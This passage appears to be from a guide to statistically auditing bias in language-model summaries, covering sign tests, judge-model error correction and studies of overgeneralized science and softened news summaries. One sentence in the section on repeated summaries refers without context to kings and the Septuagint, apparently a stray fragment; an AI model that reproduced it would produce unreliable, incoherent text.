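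Rare differences can matter too. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, too few uses for statistical significance. But one of its summaries added that a woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". The summary for the matching man did not include this. Rickman notes that a single sentence like this could influence a care professional.

A paired test also finds only the inequalities that someone thought to test for, and an overall result can hide some of those. In Young and Matthews's study, Gemini-3-Flash leaned against women by a ratio of 1.34 overall. The ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44, a slight lean against men, and 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. Breaking the results down by age, race and type of case can reveal such patterns, though more subgroups mean more chance findings.

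Reading summaries without a set hypothesis can suggest which detail to change next. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of model-written summaries of life interviews, found that the summaries emphasized work for Black women and leisure for white women, and that larger models did not necessarily do better. The women may have talked about different things, which an auditor could test by changing only the stated race in the same interview.

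## Deciding whether a pattern is real

Suppose an auditor collects 200 news articles about medical research and has a model summarize each one once. A judge model then compares the main claim in each summary with the same claim in the article. The claim is as certain as in the article in 140 summaries, more certain in 42, and less certain in 18. The model seems to overstate findings, but chance could also produce this imbalance, and so could a judge that detects strengthened claims more easily than weakened ones.

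### The sign test

The sign test measures how surprising this split would be if the model had no tendency. It leaves out the 140 unchanged summaries and treats each change as the toss of a fair coin. If *k* of *n* changes go in the more common direction, the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

$$p=2\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^n$$

For 42 changes out of 60, *p* is 0.0027, so a model with no tendency would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 375 audits. This calculation is exact, but many standard errors rely on a bell-curve approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

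A small *p*-value doesn't mean the tendency is large. The model strengthened 21% of the claims and weakened 9%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of changes that strengthen a claim runs from about 57% to 80%, so the true tendency could be quite mild.

### Testing many attributes

Now suppose that certainty was one of 20 attributes the auditor tested, along with hostility, scope and so on. If the model has no tendency on any of them and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one still gives a *p* below 0.05 is

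$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64$$

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the corrected threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the certainty result narrowly misses it. With one more strengthening and one fewer weakening, *p* would have been 0.001 and the result would have passed. An honest report would call the certainty result a promising lead.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is a less strict correction. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, and under it certainty would pass if any other attribute also had a *p* below 0.005. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies such corrections to every comparison it has run, including those a user might prefer not to report. An auditor should likewise count every test. Someone who tried four prompts for the judge on each of five attributes, and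 kept the prompt that gave the clearest result, has also run 20 tests.

### Several summaries of one source

The sign test also assumes that the 60 changes are independent. That is reasonable for 200 different articles, but it would be less reasonable if the auditor had requested five summaries each of only 40 articles. If one article says that results "point to" a benefit, the model may write "show" in several of the five summaries, and those changes would be repeated observations of how it handles one sentence.

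In an extreme case, the 60 changes come from 20 articles, three from each, and all three changes within an article go in the same direction. The model then strengthened the claims in 14 articles and weakened them in six. The proportions are the same as before, but the sign test on 20 articles gives a *p* of 0.12. The formula about kings doing evil in the Lord's eyes inflated the evidence from the Septuagint in a similar way.

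Usually summaries of one article agree only partly. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a correction from survey research by the statistician Leslie Kish. If each source supplies *m* observations and the correlation between them is ρ, then *n* observations are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three changes per article and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 changes are worth about 30.

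More sources therefore help more than more summaries of each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two effects. For *n* sources with *K* versions of each, the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}=\frac1n\left(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variation from source to source and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variation among versions of one source. Extra versions shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, which concerns answers to test questions, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves it. If the budget allows 200 summaries, one summary of each of 200 articles gives a better estimate of the model's average tendency than five summaries of each of 40. A few repeats are still useful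 for learning how much the output varies from run to run.

The simplest analysis averages the shifts for each source and treats each average as one observation. An auditor can also use a bootstrap that resamples whole sources, as evalci does, or clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a source. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters (here, sources). *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and warns that with 11 to 20, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8 to 12% of the time.

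Sources can form clusters too. Ten articles about the same drug trial probably draw on the same press release, so they are closer to one independent source than to ten.

### When the judge creates the pattern

Everything so far assumes the judge's labels are correct. But a judge that finds one kind of change more easily can make a balanced model look biased. If it detects 90% of strengthenings and 60% of weakenings, an even split appears as 60 to 40. Collecting more summaries makes this worse, because the false tendency becomes more statistically significant.

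If the judge in the medical audit has those detection rates and raises no false alarms, the auditor should compare the result with 60% instead of 50%. The *p*-value for 42 out of 60 then rises from 0.0027 to about 0.15.

Judge models miss some kinds of change more often than others. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven judge models decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers then made small edits to the claims, and human annotators established which edits should change the verdict. They set each judge's cutoff so that harmless edits rarely changed its verdict. With those cutoffs, the judges changed their verdicts for only 32% of the edits that should have mattered. Their detection rate was 12 percentage points higher for edits that widened a claim's scope than for edits that made it more certain, and the difference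 was in the same direction for all seven judges. A model that made both kinds of change equally often would therefore appear to widen scope more often than it raises certainty.

Omissions are even harder to detect. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a frontier model reviewed lists of acceptable answers in which the researchers had planted errors. On one set of lists, its detection rate for wrong additions exceeded its false-alarm rate by 28 percentage points. The margin for missing answers was four points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

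Different judges can also err in opposite directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) compared three small models' labels for tweets with human labels. Zephyr failed to flag 73% of the offensive tweets, while Mistral flagged 60% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech. On abortion, all three models were biased toward neutrality. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9% that way and the other two 43.9%. A judge with this bias would label many opposed editorials as neutral, so an auditor using it would not see that a summary had softened them.

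Kotte's most useful result shows that a model's total can be accurate even when many of its individual labels are wrong. Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of the tweets in one set were hate speech, exactly the human figure. But it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, and the two errors cancelled out. An auditor who checked only the total would have missed both. All three judges had just seven billion parameters, and the abortion test covered 280 tweets. The error rates therefore probably don't carry over to current frontier models, though the same check is still worth running on them.

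### Correcting for known error rates

To correct a judge's count, an auditor needs two numbers for each direction of change. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

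$$\text{corrected share}=\frac{\text{judged share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

The judge marked 42 of 200 summaries as strengthened, a share of 0.21. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected share is 0.16/0.85, or 0.19, which is about 38 summaries. The results depend heavily on the false alarms:

| Assumption about the judge | Strengthened | Weakened | Strengthened, as a share of changes |
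|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Finds 90% of strengthenings and 60% of weakenings, no false alarms | 47 | 30 | 61% |
| The same, with 5% false alarms in each direction | 38 | 15 | 72% |

Because most summaries contain no weakening, a false-alarm rate of just 5% would account for about half of the 18 cases of weakening that the judge flagged. Correcting only for missed changes could therefore give a worse estimate than not correcting at all.

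The error rates must come from human-labelled texts. Kotte suggests labelling 50 to 100, enough to expose a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If a judge finds 45 of 50 known strengthenings, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 79% and 96%. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 may need about 200 labelled examples to narrow the confidence interval for the corrected share to less than ten percentage points, however many outputs it scores. They advise starting with about ten examples of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

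A judge's error rates can differ between models, so rates measured on one model's outputs may not be valid for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the formula above, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies any error in the estimates. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. An auditor comparing two summarizers therefore needs separate error rates for each, and an auditor testing for unequal treatment should check the judge separately on each group of texts.

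### Validation samples

*Large Language Models*, an economics working paper by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), shows how much results can depend on arbitrary choices when nobody checks the labels. The researchers had five models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts each, and then estimated how the labels related to the company's stock returns. Changing only the model or the prompt altered the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction.

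Their remedy is to have people label a random subset, measure the judge's average error there, and subtract it. For the mean shift, this becomes

$$D_{\text{corrected}}=D_{\text{judge}}-\frac1v\sum_{i=1}^{v}\left(\text{judge's shift}_i-\text{human shift}_i\right)$$

where *v* is the number of versions that people also scored. If a judge reports a mean shift of +0.40 over 2,000 summaries, and on 200 randomly chosen ones its scores exceed the human scores by an average of 0.15, the corrected shift is +0.25.

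Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained annotators had sorted by topic. In each simulation they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250. Uncorrected estimates from the model's labels were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were close to the true value on average, and their 95% confidence intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Results were similar with only 125 human labels. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the human labels alone.

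All of this depends on human labels that the auditor trusts. The topic of a bill is fairly clear-cut, but annotators comparing the certainty of two texts have agreed only slightly better than chance. Ludwig and colleagues argue that when a concept has no agreed measurement, researchers should study where people and models differ instead of treating the model's answers as the truth. An audit of certainty could follow this advice by reporting separate results for the claims on which annotators agree.

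Validation is still inconsistent. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found 50 tasks in eight leading journals for which researchers used language models as measuring instruments. The articles reported no validation for eight of these tasks.

### Noise that looks like flattening

A judge can also produce false flattening without favouring either direction. Suppose that the true hostility of a set of letters has a variance of 1, that random scoring errors add a variance of 0.25, and that a model's summaries preserve every letter's hostility exactly. Fitting a line that predicts the summaries' scores from the letters' scores gives

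$$\text{fitted slope}=\text{true slope}\times\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{error}}}=1\times\frac{1}{1.25}=0.8$$

Random errors in the judge's scores can produce a slope of 0.8, which makes it look as though the model removed a fifth of the difference between mild and furious letters. The letters with the highest scores include many that the judge scored too high by chance. The judge scores their summaries separately and is unlikely to repeat the same errors, so the summaries' scores tend to be closer to the average. For the same reason, an auditor who picks the 20 angriest letters by score and then summarizes them will probably find that the summaries score lower, even if the model hasn't softened the tone.

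*Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* distinguishes this weakening effect of noise from the directional bias that occurs when false positives and false negatives don't balance. The two need different remedies. To correct for noise, the auditor can score every source twice. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the fraction in the formula, here 0.8. Dividing the fitted slope by this fraction recovers the true slope of 1.

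However, two runs of the same judge are unlikely to have independent errors. Ludwig and colleagues warn that a model's labels are correlated across prompts and with other models' labels. Shared errors would raise the correlation between the two sets of scores, so the correction would be too small. It is safer to have people do the second scoring. Another option is to fit the same line to human summaries of the same letters. Noise in the source scores lowers both slopes by the same proportion, so if both slopes are 0.8, there is no sign that the model flattens more than people do.

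### Blind judges

Judge models, like human coders, should not be told which text is the source or who wrote the translation or summary. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), labels naming a rival company's model raised an Anthropic judge's scores for identical texts and lowered a Google judge's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story requirements that models had selected. The judges scored sets higher when a label credited the judge's own model and lower when it credited another, whether or not the label was true. Without labels, the preference for their own work disappeared.

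Asking a judge to explain its scores is not an adequate check. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favoured answers labelled as the work of experts or humans but almost never mentioned the label in their explanations.

Removing labels doesn't fully hide which text is the original, because the original is usually longer. It helps to show the judge only a pair of matching claims, in random order, and to repeat some pairs in the opposite order.

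### Several judges

Adding more judges may not fix one judge's errors, because models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence entails another. Their errors overlapped so much that, by Kish's formula, the nine models supplied only about two independent votes. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

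Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges comparing pairs of answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were each over 90% accurate on one test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Treating every vote as a separate observation can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system was significantly better when they pooled all the votes but not when they counted each pair of answers once.

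Mixing strong and weak models made the judges' errors more independent but did not always make the verdicts more accurate. On that test, adding five smaller judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gives a stronger reason to use several judges. An ordinary confidence interval covers only the variation among the texts, even though a different judge or prompt might have given a different result. In his tests on safety ratings and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for the choice of judge and prompt.

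More data does not remove the error that comes from relying on one judge and one prompt. Messing used models to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, and calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time, because the larger sample had narrowed them around one judge's judgments. In the safety test, increasing from one judge and one prompt to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the original cost, cut it by only another 5%.

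These results are compatible with Kohli's. Messing's target value was the average over all of his judges and prompts, so his method shows how much a result depends on which judges and prompts the auditor chose. Averaging judges, like averaging several versions to recover a lost source, leaves any shared bias in place, and the auditor can detect that bias only with human labels.

### The human baseline

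Even with perfect labels, the sign test only compares the model with an even split. Suppose that people summarize the same 200 articles, strengthening 30 claims and weakening 20. Counting each strengthening as +1 and each weakening as −1, the mean shifts are

$$D_{\text{model}}=\frac{42-18}{200}=0.12\qquad\qquad D_{\text{human}}=\frac{30-20}{200}=0.05$$

The model's directional tendency is the difference, 0.07. If the two sets of summaries came from unrelated articles, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

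The human and model shifts come from the same articles, so the auditor can subtract the human shift from the model's shift for each article and test the average difference. Articles that lead people to overstate a claim probably lead the model to do so too, and subtraction removes this shared variation. If the correlation between the two sets of shifts is 0.5, *p* falls to about 0.06. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because they give more precision without requiring more data.

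### Confirming the result on new sources

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to explore many attributes, and a strict correction for multiple tests may then hide real tendencies. Using two samples avoids this. The auditor explores the first freely, writes down a single prediction, such as "the model strengthens claims more often than it weakens them", and tests only that prediction on a second sample of new articles. The significance threshold for the second sample can be 0.05 because it involves only one test. The judge, its prompt and the rules for excluding texts must stay the same across both samples.

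The second sample often needs to be larger than the first, because chance has probably exaggerated the most striking of an auditor's 20 results. With 60 changes, a split of 39 to 21 is enough to pass. A second sample of that size will pass about 84% of the time if the true share of strengthenings is 70%, but only 26% of the time if it is 60%. With a true share of 60%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 200 changes, or roughly 650 summaries if the model alters certainty as often as before.

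### A checklist for an audit

1. Write down the attribute, the expected direction, the threshold and the rules for excluding texts. If there is no clear prediction, explore one sample and reserve another for confirmation.
2. Choose many sources on varied topics, including mild and extreme ones, and make only a few versions of each.
3. Have competent people perform the same task on the same sources.
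4. Hide the origin of every text from the judges, and randomize the order.
5. Have people label a random sample of the results, plus extra examples of rare changes. Measure missed changes and false alarms separately for each direction, model and group of texts.
6. Repeat the scoring with several judges and prompts, and report how much the results vary.
7. Correct the counts or scores for the measured errors, and check whether noise could explain any flattening.
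8. Analyze the results by source, pairing each model version with its human counterpart.
9. Adjust for every test performed, then confirm the finding on new sources.
10. Report the size of the shift and its uncertainty, both before and after subtracting the human baseline.

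## Distortions found in summaries

Audits have found that when models summarize scientific papers, they often make the findings sound broader than the papers do, and that their summaries of news articles are usually calmer and less partisan than the articles. Both changes can occur in the same sentence. For example, changing "furious doctors warned that the drug may harm some infants" to "doctors warned that the drug harms infants" removes the doctors' anger, but it also removes "may" and "some", which made the warning tentative and limited it to certain infants.

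### Broader claims about science

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts and 600 summarized full medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad claim about a study's results, shown here with invented examples:

| Kind of claim | Restricted | Generalized |
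|---|---|---|
| Generic statement (no quantity, whole category) | most of these patients sleep badly | patients sleep badly |
| Present tense | the drug reduced pain | the drug reduces pain |
| Recommendation | the drug reduced pain | doctors should prescribe the drug |

A text counted as generalized if it made at least one such claim. Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with the first two.

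The paper's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. This is a net figure, calculated from 100 medical abstracts. It is the number of summaries with a generalized claim minus the 20 abstracts that already had one, and the range covers three different prompts. The paper's counts also show how many texts moved in each direction:

| Model | Restricted abstracts that became generalized (of 80) | Generalized abstracts that became restricted (of 20) | Restricted abstracts that became generalized when the prompt forbade inaccuracies (of 80) |
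|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 8 |

Only 20 abstracts made generalized claims, so a model that broadened and narrowed claims at the same rate would still broaden more abstracts than it narrowed. This may be true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broadened 18% of the restricted abstracts and narrowed 15% of the generalized ones. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% and narrowed 15%, so it appears to have a real tendency to broaden claims. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this is weak evidence that the model doesn't broaden claims, because the number of texts with generalized claims doubled from 20 abstracts to 40 summaries, with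 a *p*-value of 0.064.

Newer models generally did worse. With the simplest prompt, LLaMA 2 generalized in 51 of its summaries of the medical abstracts, and LLaMA 3.3 in 89. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 34, and ChatGPT-4o in 65. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings rewards confident, widely applicable answers, but they did not test this.

Telling the models "do not introduce any inaccuracies" seemed to backfire, nearly doubling the odds of a generalized claim. The researchers compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant. Another possible explanation is that the prompt produced longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad claim, and one such claim is enough for a text to count as generalized. The effect varied by model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers tested only one wording, so the result is a reason to distrust such instructions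 but doesn't show that they always make summaries worse.

### The comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries written by experts for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more generalized than the articles, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds ratio between the models and the experts was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

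The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and they grow much faster than probabilities do. Among the medical abstracts, for example, 20% were generalized, compared with 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries. That is about four and a half times as many, but the odds ratio is

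$$\frac{0.89/0.11}{0.20/0.80}\approx 32$$

The odds ratio of 4.85 also combines results from models that behaved very differently. The paper's regression results imply an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

The choice of baseline matters too. Experts who write for other doctors are probably more careful than most people who summarize research. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have reasons to exaggerate, and the same models might look restrained compared with them.

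### Does a general statement misstate a limited finding?

A summary can generalize a finding without misleading many readers. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT's summary said the results suggest that coffee "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. The change of tense counts as a generalization, but researchers run trials to learn what coffee does, and "suggest" marks the sentence as an inference.

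The abstract of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omits the doses, the time frame and the comparison with a placebo, and it adds a claim of safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

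Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalizations are justified and useful, but they did not judge whether the evidence supported each one. They compared each summary with its source, reasoning that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope the authors chose. That rule is sensible for a summary, but it means their percentages measure how often models broadened the wording. The share of summaries that would mislead a reader is probably smaller. To measure that share, an auditor could give people either the abstract or the summary and ask how many patients they would expect the treatment to help.

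*Generics in science communication* (2026) adds a possible cause. Language models rated scientific conclusions and generic statements more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generic statements for reporting science, while the people surveyed clearly disliked them. A model that rates "the drug reduces pain" as more credible than people do may overuse such sentences.

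The newest models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Evidence about later models is less direct. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about cancer research papers with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven errors. All the models often omitted information that the experts had included. Unlike a request for a summary, though, a specific question indicates which details matter. In Belem and colleagues' study, small models from 2025 and 2026 still changed how certain findings sounded when rewriting them as news.

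### News summaries in three browsers

Xia and colleagues audited the summary buttons built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In February and March 2026, they collected 41,331 summaries, one from each browser for each of 13,777 political articles. The articles came from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right.

To measure accuracy, GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and checked them against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. The supported share averaged 88.3% for Edge, 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome. Within each browser, the averages for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets differed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

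An annotator read 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found 163 that the articles did not fully support. The most common problem, with 51 cases, was wrong attribution, for example when a summary merged two people's statements and credited both people with everything. Another 37 sentences overstated or overinterpreted the article. Nine sentences, about 1% of the total, contained invented claims, but each was in a different summary, so one in ten summaries contained an invented claim.

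The browsers' summaries were also milder than the news articles. In this table, the second and third columns are averages over the three browsers, and the last four show how common each attribute was in the articles and in each browser's summaries.

| Attribute | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries gained it | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
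| Left or right slant | 31% | 5% | 39% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| Negativity | 35% | 9% | 49% | 35% | 35% | 38% |
| Anger | 56% | 2% | 60% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| Fear | 21% | 12% | 78% | 65% | 72% | 72% |

Every browser's summaries contained much less anger than the original articles. The evidence on slant is weaker, especially for Comet. Comet made about a fifth of the slanted articles more neutral, but it also gave many neutral articles a slant, so overall slant barely changed. Labelling errors alone can produce apparent shifts in both directions. GPT-5.2, which judged slant, agreed with a human annotator on 80% of texts, so it probably labelled some neutral articles as slanted and then labelled their summaries correctly.

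Another problem is that GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore viewpoints that a text merely describes when judging slant. If a columnist writes that a tariff is a disgrace, and the summary reads "The columnist argues that the tariff is a disgrace", GPT-5.2 should label the column slanted and the summary neutral, even though the summary reports the opinion faithfully.

The audit also had no human summaries, so the results show a shift from the source but not a directional tendency.

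### Praise and criticism of the two parties

On average, 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans received summaries that were more neutral than the originals, compared with 22.6% of the articles critical of them. For Democrats the figures were close, at 34.9% of favourable articles and 33.3% of critical ones.

Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries to find out why. They suggest that praise often consists of flattering emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, while criticism is more often the substance of the article. Articles critical of Republicans also tend to focus only on that criticism, while criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in an article that praises Republicans. In the full sample, 27% of the anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

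The published totals can help check this explanation. The percentages above leave out summaries that express a stance their article lacks. The last three columns below include them by comparing how many summaries and how many articles have each stance.

| Stance | Articles | Became more neutral | Net change, Edge | Net change, Chrome | Net change, Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41% | −44% | −22% | −14% |
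| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 23% | −20% | −19% | −15% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 35% | −16% | −17% | −5% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33% | −33% | −25% | −22% |

In Chrome and Comet, most of the difference between pro-Republican and anti-Republican articles disappears. Labelling errors may have created some of the difference, because pro-Republican articles were rare and wrongly included articles usually make up a larger share of a rare category.

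Criticism of Democrats still declined more than criticism of Republicans in all three browsers, which fits the suggestion that it was more often a side theme. But in the Democratic rows, praise declined less than criticism, which doesn't fit the idea that praise is easier to lose.

In Edge's summaries, the number of pro-Republican texts fell by 44%, far more than for any other stance in any browser. Edge usually introduced its summaries as "clear, concise", but it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may soften pro-Republican content more strongly. They could not see the instructions that Microsoft gives the model, so the cause is unknown. A paired test that swapped the parties would help show whether the party itself makes the difference.

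### When softening is a distortion

Xia and colleagues count less slant, anger and fear as improvements. They often are for a reader who wants to know what happened in Congress and may be glad to skip the insults. The browsers also removed sensationalism from 87% of the few articles that had it.

The same change can mislead someone who wants to know what a writer thinks. In one case, Comet's summary described an article as arguing that it is misleading to blame Trump for something. Edge's summary made this defence read more like a discussion, describing the article as discussing whether Trump was responsible and arguing that his critics oversimplify the facts.

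Whether removing emotion distorts a text depends partly on whose emotion it is. A summary can drop a reporter's word "shocking" and still describe the budget, but if the article reports that residents were shocked, their reaction is one of its facts. Readers can also learn from a writer's anger how serious the writer thinks a problem is. A calm summary can preserve this by reporting it, for instance by saying that the author condemns the budget as reckless. The audit's scores don't separate these cases, so they can't be used to tell how much of the softening helped readers.

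Summaries sometimes made articles more alarming. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three summaries all did, usually because the summaries stated threats and criticism more directly, with less hedging. An MSNBC article discussed the proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks" in 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. Its summaries opened by stating bluntly that the checks were almost certainly not coming. Another article began by saying that firefighters had controlled a fire, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out. As with the science summaries, shortening the text removed details that had limited the claims.

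### Other studies of slant

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also found that summaries drift toward the political centre, but its evidence is unclear. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, summarized 1,000 news articles, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled each summary left, centre or right. When the prompt asked for a faithful summary, the label matched the article's published rating only 38 to 44% of the time, and most of the mismatched summaries were labelled centre. In a separate test, the best model that read full articles matched the ratings only 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Much of the drift may therefore come from the labelling or the ratings rather than the summaries.

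*When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) examined summaries of 20,344 articles on five disputed issues and found a consistent pro-Democratic bias, strongest on gun control. Xia and colleagues found the reverse on guns. The browsers made 36% of left-leaning articles about guns more neutral, compared with 28% of right-leaning ones. Their sample had only 162 articles on guns, and the models were about two years newer, so either could explain the difference. One model's lean on an issue is evidently a poor guide to another model's lean on the same issue.

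Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested four older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on news interviews and product reviews. In 21.9% of summaries, the tone (positive, neutral or negative) differed from the source's. The changes went in both directions. With GPT-3.5, for example, 11.2% of the interviews went from negative to neutral and 8.6% went from neutral to negative. Summaries of reviews more often lost praise than gained it. Reversals between positive and negative were rare.

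### Who gets left out of a debate

A summary of a debate can describe every speech it mentions fairly and still favour some speakers by leaving others out. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* tested this with 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. Five models summarized each debate. Another model then read only each summary and extracted what the summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers scored how closely the extract matched the original speech. A speaker the summary didn't mention scored zero.

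The table shows the scores implied by the researchers' regression results when a model summarized a whole debate in one step.

| Model | First speaker | Lowest point in the debate | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.40, at the end | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.16, two thirds through | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.17, two thirds through | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08, near the middle | 0.19 |
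| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06, near the middle | 0.11 |

Both Claude models favoured the early speakers. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which are much smaller, did somewhat better with the last speakers but left out many from the middle entirely. GPT-5 treated the speakers most evenly.

Some preference for the first and last speakers may be reasonable, because debates in the European Parliament often open with the member responsible for the report, and the European Commission often replies at the end. Human summarizers might give these speakers more room too, though the study had no human summaries for comparison. But GPT-5's results show that a summary can keep more of the middle of a debate.

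After allowing for speaking order, the researchers found that the Claude models represented left-of-centre parties better than others. Phi-4 did too, but only when it first summarized each speech separately. The researchers attribute the gap to omission rather than misrepresentation, because the summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. It is hard to be sure of this because the researchers gave a summary a perfect mark for not misrepresenting a speaker even when it ignored that speaker completely. A party that the summaries often ignored would therefore appear to be represented accurately.

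The score also measures meaning only roughly. In a small invented debate about spending on doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.50, while a fair paraphrase scored 0.56.

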